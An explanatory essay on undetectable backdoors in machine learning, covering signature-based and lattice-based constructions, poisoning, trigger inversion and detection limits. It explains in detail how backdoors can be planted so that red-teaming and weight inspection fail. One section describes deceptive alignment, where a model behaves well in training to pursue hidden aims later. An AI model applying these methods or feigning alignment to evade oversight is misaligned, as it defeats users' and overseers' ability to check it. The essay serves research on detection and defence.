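# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning, and whether hidden motives can be found by inspection

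## What a backdoor is and what it would mean to find one

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that appears on special inputs and is absent on ordinary ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the danger with the example of a bank that wants a program to decide whether to approve loans, based on each customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank lacks the computing power and expertise to build the program, so it hires an outside company called Snoogle. The program does well when the bank tests it on applications it had set aside. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. A customer whom the program would refuse at 50,000 dollars might get approval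 at 50,017, and Snoogle can sell that advice.

The bank's test misses this because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits. If one application in a billion has them, a test on ten thousand applications will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Accuracy is an average over typical inputs, and a behaviour this rare has no visible effect on it. The bank could also look inside the program, but it is much less obvious whether that would help, and the answer depends on what there is to look at.

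### Models, training and clean models

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a neural network, the input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. In symbols, layer i computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). The last layer gives the answer, which is approve or refuse for the bank, or a probability for each possible next word in a language model. Normally a training procedure sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. Training usually starts from random weights, called the random initialisation, so two runs on the same data can end with quite different weights even if nobody has tampered with either.

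A clean model is one that the honest training procedure produced, with no backdoor planted. Because that procedure is random, it can produce many different clean models, some more probable than others. The reference distribution is the collection of these models with their probabilities. A defender inspecting a suspicious model therefore has no single correct set of weights to compare it with, and can at most ask whether the model looks like something honest training would have produced.

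Goldwasser and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. They pair the honest training procedure with a dishonest one, which outputs a model h* and a secret backdoor key. A second algorithm takes the key and any input x and returns an input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer: h*(x′) = −h*(x), if the two possible answers are +1 and −1. In the bank's case, the key is whatever Snoogle uses to work out the digits. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. If the same trigger works for every input, anyone who sees it once can reuse it without the key, but if the right change depends on the input, seeing one altered application may not help with the next.

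The first demonstrations date from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. The backdoor reduced its accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

Honestly trained classifiers also make mistakes on some slightly altered inputs. These inputs, called adversarial examples, are easy to confuse with backdoors. Anyone with enough patience can look for an adversarial example, but using a backdoor of the kind just defined requires the key. The size of the change also differs. For inputs made up of d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put it at around √d for a naturally occurring adversarial example and around d^ε, for some small ε, for their backdoor. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, those changes are 100 and about 2.5.

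### How a backdoor gets in

The best-known route is poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. Some of the examples carry the trigger and a wrong label, and the model learns to associate the two while learning its real task. Poisoning needs the least access of any route, since the attacker may only have to put material on the web where a developer will later collect it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, mentions successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the training data, or five examples in 100,000.

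An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering only with the randomness used in training, leaving the data and procedure unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a rigged random number generator is enough to do this for certain simple networks. An audit could therefore miss the backdoor even if the bank supplied the data itself and demanded a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on exactly that data. The bank would also need to check where the random numbers came from.

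An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for neurons (individual units in a layer) that they could switch off without hurting accuracy. They increased the weights leading into some of these neurons so that they responded strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to anything else, then connected them to the answer they wanted. The method needed a few sample inputs, but no training and no access to the original training data. Across four image datasets and four network designs, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Reese and colleagues also list changes to the network's architecture (how its units are connected), for an attacker who controls the design.

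Inspecting the training data can in principle catch poisoned examples, but not rigged random numbers or edited weights, which leave no mark in the data. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that many defences that inspect the model look for traces that poisoning tends to leave, and that a backdoor made by hand need not leave them.

### Four tasks that "finding a backdoor" can mean

People often run together four different tasks here, and then quote a result about one of them as if it settled another.

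The first task is to decide whether a model has a backdoor. This is called static detection, and the defender judges the model as a whole, without a particular input to examine. One approach is to compute statistics of the weights and compare them with those of models known to be clean. But a bad model can look like a backdoored one. If a classifier keeps getting one category wrong, the cause may be a planted behaviour or just poor training. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout their programme.

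Finding the trigger is a separate task from detecting that a backdoor exists. In trigger inversion, the defender works backwards from a suspicious output, searching for a pattern that produces it on many inputs. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach their programme tried, though it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A defender who finds the trigger has usually also shown that the network has a backdoor, unless the pattern turns out to be an adversarial example. But detecting a backdoor doesn't always make it possible to find the trigger. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, an expert reading the network may well notice the extra machinery and still have no feasible way to compute even one input that activates the backdoor.

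Runtime detection means noticing a backdoor's activation as it happens. The defender has a model and an input it is about to process, and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. This is easier in one respect, because the attacker has to supply the trigger and the defender does not have to search for it. But the check has to run on every input, and it has to catch the one that contains the trigger. A bank with a good filter might not learn that its model has a backdoor until somebody tries to exploit it.

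The remaining task is removal, changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. A cautious owner can treat every model this way, without knowing the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. But Reese and colleagues warn that treatment always reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, that an owner whose model was clean loses this accuracy for no benefit, and that there is no guarantee of having removed everything. Retraining a model for a new purpose may not remove a backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier to recognise Swedish road signs, the new classifier still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

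A proof that static detection is infeasible also rules out trigger search, at least where clean models have nothing resembling a trigger, because a successful search would distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. It does not rule out runtime detection or removal.

### What "undetectable" means, and what it rests on

Before 2022, papers on backdoors mostly called a backdoor "undetectable" if it got past the detectors that people had tried. Better detectors often appeared the next year. Goldwasser and colleagues borrowed a stricter definition from cryptography, under which no efficient detector can find the backdoor, including detectors that nobody has invented yet.

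A procedure is "efficient" in the technical sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size n (polynomial time). If the time grows as n³, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles the work, and by n = 300 the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. This definition favors the defender, because a procedure taking n⁵⁰ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could run it.

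A distinguisher is any procedure that is given a model and guesses whether it is clean or backdoored. Write h for a model from honest training, h* for one from the dishonest procedure, and A(h) = 1 when distinguisher A answers "backdoored". The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one over any other fixed power of n. In other words, A cries "backdoored" about as often at clean models as at backdoored ones, so its opinion is worth nothing. If A may only query the model and see its answers, the backdoor is black-box undetectable. If A may also read every weight, it is white-box undetectable. Both guarantees concern effort. There may well be a difference between the two populations of models that a computer with unlimited time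 could find. Where even that computer would do no better than guessing, the backdoor is statistically undetectable.

The proofs cover detectors that do not exist yet by showing that any successful detector would also solve some problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The most basic such belief is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient procedure has a noticeable chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since multiplication is quick and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Such functions suit someone planting a backdoor, because the attacker only has to choose a secret and compute the function, while the defender sees only the result and would have to reverse it.

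Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks that question as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he does not expect AI to settle it soon. A proof that P and NP differ would not establish that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on typical ones. The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes only that one-way functions exist. Their main white-box theorem relies on the more specific assumption that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points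 in many dimensions) are hard.

All of these theorems therefore show only that no efficient detector exists if the assumption holds. The assumption seems reasonable, given how much working cryptography depends on assumptions of the same kind, but it could be false. The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, so applying them to one model of fixed size requires a further judgement about how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

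### Hidden motives without an attacker

Snoogle deliberately hides a backdoor in the model it supplies. A related worry is that an advanced AI system could have a hidden motive that nobody planted, which would look much the same from outside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so serves aims it will pursue later.

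The paper gives a small example in which a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it has acquired the aim of reaching corner B as many times as possible. There are five runs, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B during training, the modification changes its aim to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understands this will therefore behave perfectly throughout training. The example assumes that understanding. The paper proposes that, in general, a system needs an aim that extends beyond the next modification, some model of what training is selecting for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually go away to behave this way.

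Deceptive alignment closely resembles a backdoor. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, compares the deceptively aligned model to the backdoored model, the model with the intended aims to the clean one, and any clue that training is over to the trigger. In a short talk on the same work, also titled *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) gives a secret password as an example of a trigger an attacker might plant in a language model. A deceptive model would respond instead to signs that it is now in real use. Hilton studies the version with an attacker because it amounts to a worst-case assumption about training.

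That assumption may be too strong. A deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training, so treating it as backdoored means treating the training process as an adversary. ARC acknowledges that an adversary with no constraints always wins, and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

Results about backdoors do not directly show that confirming a model's motives is harder than instilling them. In the theorems, the planter has the advantage because they chose a secret that the inspector does not know. Ordinary training involves no such secret, as far as anyone knows. Nobody has a supply of models with certifiably good motives to serve as the reference distribution either, and without one it is unclear what a detector of bad motives would have to tell apart.

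## Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

Suppose the bank can run Snoogle's program on as many made-up loan applications as it likes, but cannot look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, Snoogle can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that the bank has no realistic chance of finding this way, whatever training procedure the bank asked for.

### The definition

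Let Train be the honest training procedure, Backdoor the dishonest one, and Activate the algorithm that uses the backdoor key to turn an input x into a triggering input x′. Formally, the backdoor is the pair (Backdoor, Activate). Both algorithms must be efficient, and Activate must keep its change small:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

The number γ limits how far Activate may move the input, in whatever measure of distance suits the data. A security parameter n sets how hard the backdoor is to find. In the construction below, n is the length of a signature in bits. A longer signature makes the backdoor safer for Snoogle but requires altering more of the application.

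Secrecy is a separate requirement, defined by comparing h*, the model from Backdoor, with h, the model from Train. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs "backdoored" for h* and for h. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every distribution of training data, every efficient distinguisher that can only query the model has a negligible advantage.

A can choose each query based on all the earlier answers, so the definition covers a test on held-out applications, a team of people trying to provoke bad answers, and any automated search that runs in polynomial time.

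So h* must match h on accuracy and on anything else the bank can measure by running the program. Goldwasser and colleagues highlight robustness, the absence of adversarial examples. Even if a training procedure guaranteed perfectly robust classifiers, Snoogle could still deliver a classifier in which every application has a nearby version that gets the opposite answer. No efficient series of queries would let the bank distinguish it from a robust one.

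### A password is almost enough

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple backdoor. The program checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a secret password. If they do, it outputs the answer that another of those bits specifies. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like h.

This backdoor is already black-box undetectable. If the password is n random bits, a query matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a miss rules out only one candidate. The chance of finding it within q queries is at most q/2ⁿ, which is negligible for any polynomial number of queries. The argument doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

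But Kalavasis and colleagues point out two flaws in the password. It appears in the program, so anyone who reads the program can use the backdoor. A single altered application also reveals it, so Snoogle's first customer could start a competing business.

Goldwasser and colleagues start from a slightly better version, which divides the input's coordinates into n groups, computes a parity from each, and compares the n parities with a secret n-bit string. Activate flips the sign of one coordinate in every group with the wrong parity, so the changes needed differ from one application to the next. But someone who reads the network or collects enough altered applications can still work out the rule and use it.

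Snoogle could hide the password from people who read the program by storing it only in scrambled form. The program would apply a one-way function to the relevant bits and compare the result with a stored value. To recover the password from that value, a reader would have to reverse the function. But the first customer would still have the password. Snoogle needs a secret that produces a different trigger for each application, and a way for the program to recognise those triggers without containing the secret.

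### Signatures as triggers

A digital signature scheme does this with three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a private signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m. Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects. For example, a phone that installs only updates signed by its manufacturer holds vk and can check any update, but somebody who takes the phone apart finds nothing that would let them sign an update of their own.

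The security guarantee is strong unforgeability, which means that every efficient forger wins the following game with probability at most negl(n). The forger is given vk and may ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the previous signatures. It wins if it then produces a message and a valid signature that it did not receive as a pair, so a new signature on an old message counts. Cryptographers proved around 1990 that such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

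To plant the backdoor, Snoogle takes a trained model h whose inputs are strings of bits and reads every input as three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is n bits long, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. Snoogle runs Gen, builds vk into the program and keeps sk as the backdoor key. The new model is

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,
h*(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

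In an ordinary application, the last n bits are the low-order digits of a few numbers. They don't form a valid signature, so Verify rejects them and the applicant gets the answer h would have given. When a customer pays for an approval, Activate sets y = 0 (which makes the output +1), computes σ = Sign(sk, (w, y)) and writes both into the application. This leaves w unchanged and alters at most n + 1 bits. With n = 256, that is at most 257 bits, and usually about half as many, because many of the old bits will already be right.

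The method works for any h, and Snoogle doesn't need the training data. h* can also be a single neural network instead of a conventional program with a network inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network can do the verification in parallel with the original computation. For certain lattice-based signature schemes, this takes only four layers, so a network that already has four or more gets no deeper.

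### Why searching fails

Suppose, for illustration, that signatures are 256 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. An application with random final bits activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If the bank runs 10²⁰ such tests, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion tests a second, its chance of triggering the backdoor even once is about 10⁻⁵⁷.

Instead of testing at random, a sensible bank might change a few digits at a time and keep the changes that move the program towards a different answer, which is a common way to look for adversarial examples. This doesn't help it find the backdoor, because h* gives exactly the same output as h whenever the signature is invalid. A signature with one wrong bit has the same effect as one with two hundred, so the bank can't tell whether a change has brought it closer to a valid signature.

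That rules out one strategy, but the bank might think of a better one. The proof covers every strategy at once by a reduction, which shows that any successful search could be used to forge signatures.

Suppose that some efficient algorithm A can tell h from h* by queries, with advantage ε. The forger receives a verification key vk but not the signing key. It runs Train to get a model h, then runs A, checking each of A's queries with Verify before answering it using h. If a query contains a valid signature, the forger stops and outputs that signature as its forgery.

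Up to that moment, h and h* agree on every query A has made, so A behaves as it would if it were querying h*. A can therefore have an advantage of ε only if it submits a valid signature with probability at least ε, so the forger succeeds at least that often. The forger is efficient because Train, A and Verify are. If the signature scheme is secure, ε must be negligible.

The forger in this argument never asks for a signature, so a weaker guarantee than strong unforgeability would be enough. The argument also gives a stronger conclusion if the forger builds all of h* around the stranger's key and gives A every weight. If A then finds any input on which h* and h differ, that input must contain a valid signature, so A has again produced a forgery. The bank may well learn from the weights that something is wrong, but this doesn't help it find a triggering application.

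The full theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure Train there is a backdoor (Backdoor, Activate) that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Non-replicable means, roughly, that seeing some triggering inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A password achieves black-box undetectability without any assumption, so the assumption that one-way functions exist is used for non-replicability and for protection against people who read the model.

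If P equalled NP, an efficient procedure could forge every signature. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) discusses Anthropic's proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. The result does not supply a one-way function. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that an AI solution to P versus NP would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. The danger would come from a fast, practical algorithm showing that P equals NP.

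The theorem requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, but Snoogle would have to pick a particular one, and that one could also turn out to be insecure. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Claude model took a few hours to recover working signing keys for two test instances of HAWK-256, a scheme that nobody had deployed. If Snoogle had used HAWK-256, a bank that could read the verification key might have been able to make its own triggering applications.

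### Seeing triggers does not help

A customer who buys an altered application from Snoogle gets a valid signature with it. Nobody else can use that signature, because it covers all of w, including the customer's name and income. Changing any of these details makes the signature invalid, so the customer can submit the same application again but cannot use the signature to alter a brother's application.

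Goldwasser and colleagues formally define non-replicability by comparing two attackers who both have h*. One can also send inputs to Activate and see the altered versions. Each attacker tries to produce two nearby inputs that get opposite answers from h*. The one with access to Activate may not reuse an altered input it received, since it could otherwise pair that input with a different unaltered neighbour and present the pair as new. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access, some efficient attacker without access succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference.

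h may have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone could find with or without the backdoor. If it does, no construction can guarantee that nobody without the key can find such a pair. Non-replicability would give that guarantee only if honest training produced perfectly robust models.

In the proof that the signature construction has this property, the attacker without access generates a fresh pair of keys and swaps its own verification key into h*. Because it holds the matching signing key, it can simulate Activate itself while running the other attacker on this modified model. Strong unforgeability prevents the other attacker from producing an altered input with a new valid signature, even after seeing as many genuine signatures as it wants. Any altered input that the other attacker does produce must therefore exploit a weakness in h, and the original h* has the same weakness.

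The bank could therefore catch a thousand of Snoogle's customers and be no closer to producing an example of its own. But it has to worry only about people who have dealt with Snoogle, whereas with a password, one careless customer would open the program to every fraudster who heard about it.

### What a reader of the weights can see

The construction does not hide the verification step, which sits beside the original network with vk written into it. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes for a course taught by one of the theorem's four authors, says that someone with the weights could inspect this circuit directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls it easy to discover. Goldwasser and colleagues say only that it may be possible to tell that the model has a backdoor. They expect the lattice version to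 look more like a naturally trained network, though they could not prove that it would pass for one. The theorem does not settle how easily an auditor would spot such a circuit in a very large model.

An auditor who finds the circuit knows that the model has a backdoor and can read the exact rule that activates it, but cannot write an application that would set it off. They can still test any application for a valid signature, and could reject the ones that have it or remove the circuit.

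So the result is most worrying for people who only query a model, such as customers of a company that keeps its weights private. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that even these users could destroy any signature in the last n coordinates of each input by overwriting them with random bits, although they would have to know or guess where Snoogle had put the signature.

### Language models

The theorem covers any classifier, but language models produce text, and current ones use a specific network design called the transformer. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and co-authors (2024) built cryptographic backdoors for transformers by compiling the cryptographic operations directly into the weights, so the model does not have to learn them from examples. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient procedure without the key can find an input that activates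 it. Eggen and colleagues report that the transformer construction is unelicitable even when the searcher has all the weights, but that it is not fully white-box undetectable. The signature backdoor in a classifier has the same strengths and weaknesses.

Developers often check a language model by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour from it. If the cryptographic assumption holds, red-teaming fails to reveal an unelicitable backdoor, however long it continues. A clean red-teaming report is then evidence about the behaviour that ordinary prompts and clever searches can reach, but almost no evidence about behaviour hidden by such a backdoor.

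Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the signature construction in image classifiers as an attack and also found legitimate uses for it. For example, an owner who suspects that someone has stolen a model can demonstrate ownership by producing inputs that activate the hidden behaviour, since nobody else could have made them.

### Who could plant one

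The construction depends on Snoogle controlling the finished model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data cannot install a backdoor this strong, as long as the secret rule affects training only through the examples' labels.

In the proof, V is the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If training on labelled examples yields a model that follows V on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V too. So if V is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker's training run, which is also efficient, could not have learned it either.

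Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023. In one version, the rule was whether the number at a secret position was 512 or more. After training with 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models followed the rule on new sequences with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. The other version multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, took the remainder after division by 1024, and checked whether that was 512 or more. Attacker and defender both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified their training examples with 82 to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic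 security, so the experiment shows only that this kind of training fails on such a rule.

The theorem also assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggering or not, which a defender who has never seen the backdoor activate doesn't have. Kaneko tried to get around this by using an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers from the weights, then running the model to label them. When the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to appear in the text, these examples were good enough to recover the rule, though it often took more of them. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within the limit of 10,000 examples.

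## Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find

An auditor who reads the network can spot the signature backdoor because its verification circuit is visible. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for one simple kind of network and proved that it is white-box undetectable. Even with every weight, the training data and the random numbers used in training, an efficient auditor can do no better than guess whether the network has the backdoor.

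Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights is much harder for Snoogle than hiding it from a tester. Snoogle can't add a circuit, store a key or include a step that checks for a trigger, because honest training would not have produced any of these. The weights as a whole have to look like a draw from honest training, and the model still has to respond to the key.

### A network with a random first layer

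The construction uses Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a list of d random weights, g_i, with one weight for each number in the input x, and a random phase b_i between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products (a sum written ⟨g_i, x⟩), adds the phase and takes a cosine:

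φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)).

The result is called a feature. The network multiplies each feature by a further weight w_i and answers with the sign of the total:

h(x) = sgn(w_1 φ_1(x) + … + w_m φ_m(x)).

Every number in g_i is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers stay fixed, and training sets only the w_i. Finding the w_i is a fairly easy problem, so the method takes little compute.

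An untrained layer is useful because it gives nearby inputs similar features and distant inputs unrelated ones. The last layer can then draw quite complicated boundaries between approvals and refusals just by weighting those features.

Snoogle can also hide something in the untrained layer. An auditor expects the layer's m × d numbers to look random whatever the training data were. If Snoogle can find numbers that look random but are not, later training will not change them.

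### Gaussian pancakes

Snoogle first chooses a key, a list of d numbers, most of them zero. It then draws each g_i so that ⟨g_i, key⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. A simple way to do this is to draw random vectors as an honest trainer would and keep only those that meet the condition.

Each g_i is a point in d-dimensional space. Honest draws form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In two dimensions, anyone who plotted the points would see the layers as stripes.

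In a high-dimensional space, an auditor can see the layers only by looking along almost exactly the right direction. Suppose the key has ten non-zero entries and a length of 2√10, or about 6.3. The layers are then about 0.16 apart along the key, in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1. An auditor who looks along a direction nine degrees away sees a nearly perfect bell curve, with ripples of less than one part in a hundred million. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension.

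Spectral detectors, which look for a direction in which the weights have unusually high variance, also fail because the layers follow the bell curve so closely. With a key of length 6.3, the variance along the key differs from 1 only after more than 300 decimal places.

### Adding the key flips every feature

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input:

x′ = x + key.

Let t_i = ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i, the number that the unit multiplies by 2π before taking the cosine. Adding the key to x adds ⟨g_i, key⟩ to t_i, and Snoogle has arranged for this to be a whole number plus one half. The whole number makes no difference, because cos(2πt) repeats every time t increases by 1. The half reverses the sign:

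cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = cos(2πt + π) = −cos(2πt).

Here is a network with three features, where a positive total means approval:

| Feature | Weight w | t before | Feature before | ⟨g, key⟩ | t after | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 3.60 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | −1.20 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.35 | −0.59 |

Before Snoogle adds the key, the total is 0.81 − 0.62 − 0.59 = −0.40, so the network refuses the loan. Adding the key changes the sign of every term, so the total becomes +0.40 and the network approves the loan.

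Snoogle doesn't need to know the weights w for this. Whatever weights training chooses, and by whatever method, the total changes sign when all the features do. Training can't remove the backdoor by accident, because it adjusts only w. (A constant added to the total would spoil the symmetry, but this kind of network has none.)

The products are only close to half-integers, so each feature changes sign with a small error. If every product is within δ of a half-integer and the weight vector w has norm 1, the error in the total is on the order of √m · δ. The answer flips as long as the original total was further from zero than this error. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves no input with a total too close to zero, and Snoogle can make δ as small as needed.

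Snoogle's key is the same for every input, so a customer who subtracts the original application from the altered one has the key and can sell it. The signature backdoor did not have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, an efficient distinguisher with a complete description of the network has only a negligible advantage in telling Snoogle's networks from honest ones, whatever the distribution of training data. For an input of d numbers, Snoogle can also choose any whole number c and limit the key to about d^(1/c) non-zero entries, with a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 4, the key changes ten of the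 numbers and has length 6.3.

The proof first turns a detector of backdoored networks into a detector of pancakes. Suppose an analyst receives m vectors that are either all normal draws or all pancakes with an unknown key. The analyst installs them as the first layer of a network, draws the phases and trains w on some data. The result is an honestly trained network if the vectors were normal, and exactly what Snoogle would have produced if they were pancakes. Running the detector on the network then shows where the vectors came from.

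This also explains why the training data don't help the auditor. The analyst had the data too, and could do all the training without knowing which kind of vectors were being used. A bank that retrains the last layer on top of Snoogle's first layer will also find nothing wrong, because Snoogle altered only the random numbers, not the data or the procedure.

The next step connects pancakes to a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random normal vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. In one case, z is random and has nothing to do with y. In the other,

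z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√n for vectors with n entries, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to decide which case it is.

Someone with a pancake detector could test whether z is related to y by keeping only the pairs (y, z) with z close to 1/2 and running the detector on the remaining y vectors. If z is unrelated to y, these vectors are still ordinary normal draws. Otherwise, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer for all of them, so they follow the pancake distribution with key γs.

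A key made this way has no zeros. To make a key that changes only a few numbers, Snoogle makes pancakes in a small number of dimensions, spreads their coordinates over randomly chosen positions in a longer vector, and fills the other positions with draws from an ordinary normal distribution. An analyst can turn the smaller problem into the larger one in the same way, so finding the sparse key is at least as hard as solving the smaller problem.

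The last step is a 2021 theorem by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, which shows that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. One version of the problem is to decide whether the lattice's shortest non-zero vector is shorter than some length ℓ or at least αℓ long, where α grows as a fixed power of the dimension. Another is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. The backdoor theorem needs only one of these two problems to be hard.

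It also needs the problem to be hard only in the worst case. An efficient quantum algorithm that fails on even a few lattices in each dimension has not solved the problem. The reduction turns any instance of the lattice problem into random CLWE samples of the kind Snoogle relies on. This is an unusually good foundation, because most cryptographic assumptions require typical instances to be hard.

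Some further evidence doesn't depend on lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the sample, need more than polynomial effort to recognise closely related distributions. Many practical detectors work in roughly this way. The backdoor is still statistically detectable, because a computer with enough samples and unlimited time could try every direction until it found the layers.

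### A second construction, with a weaker guarantee

Modern networks rarely use cosines, so Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for the ReLU, a more common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer is again random and untrained. The network averages its features and answers +1 if the average is above a threshold, the only number learned in training.

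Here Snoogle gives the weights slightly more variance in one secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries. Weights sampled honestly come from the normal distribution N(0, I), which has variance 1 in every direction. Snoogle's come from N(0, I + θνν^T), which has variance 1 + θ along ν and variance 1 at right angles to it. Adding λν to the input makes the first layer respond more strongly.

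For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 1/√(2π), or 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, altering the input typically raises the average to about 1.7. The alteration only pushes answers upwards, so it can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. The secret direction accounts for only part of the increase, since the same change to the input would raise the average to about 1.3 in an honest network.

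Detecting ν is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction of extra variance that involves only a few coordinates. Its hardness follows from a conjecture about planted cliques. In a random graph on n points, each pair is connected with probability 1/2. Someone may then secretly plant a clique by choosing k of the points and connecting them all to each other. If k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether the graph contains a planted clique.

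Eggen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than the cosine network's. The best efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the problem grows, but might not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. It could shrink as slowly as 1/n, for example. If the advantage were 1/100, and clean and backdoored models were equally common, the detector would be right about 50.5% of the time. That is nearly useless for judging one model, but an auditor with tens of thousands of models from the same supplier could combine the results and discover that the supplier was planting backdoors.

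### Why robustness becomes hard to certify

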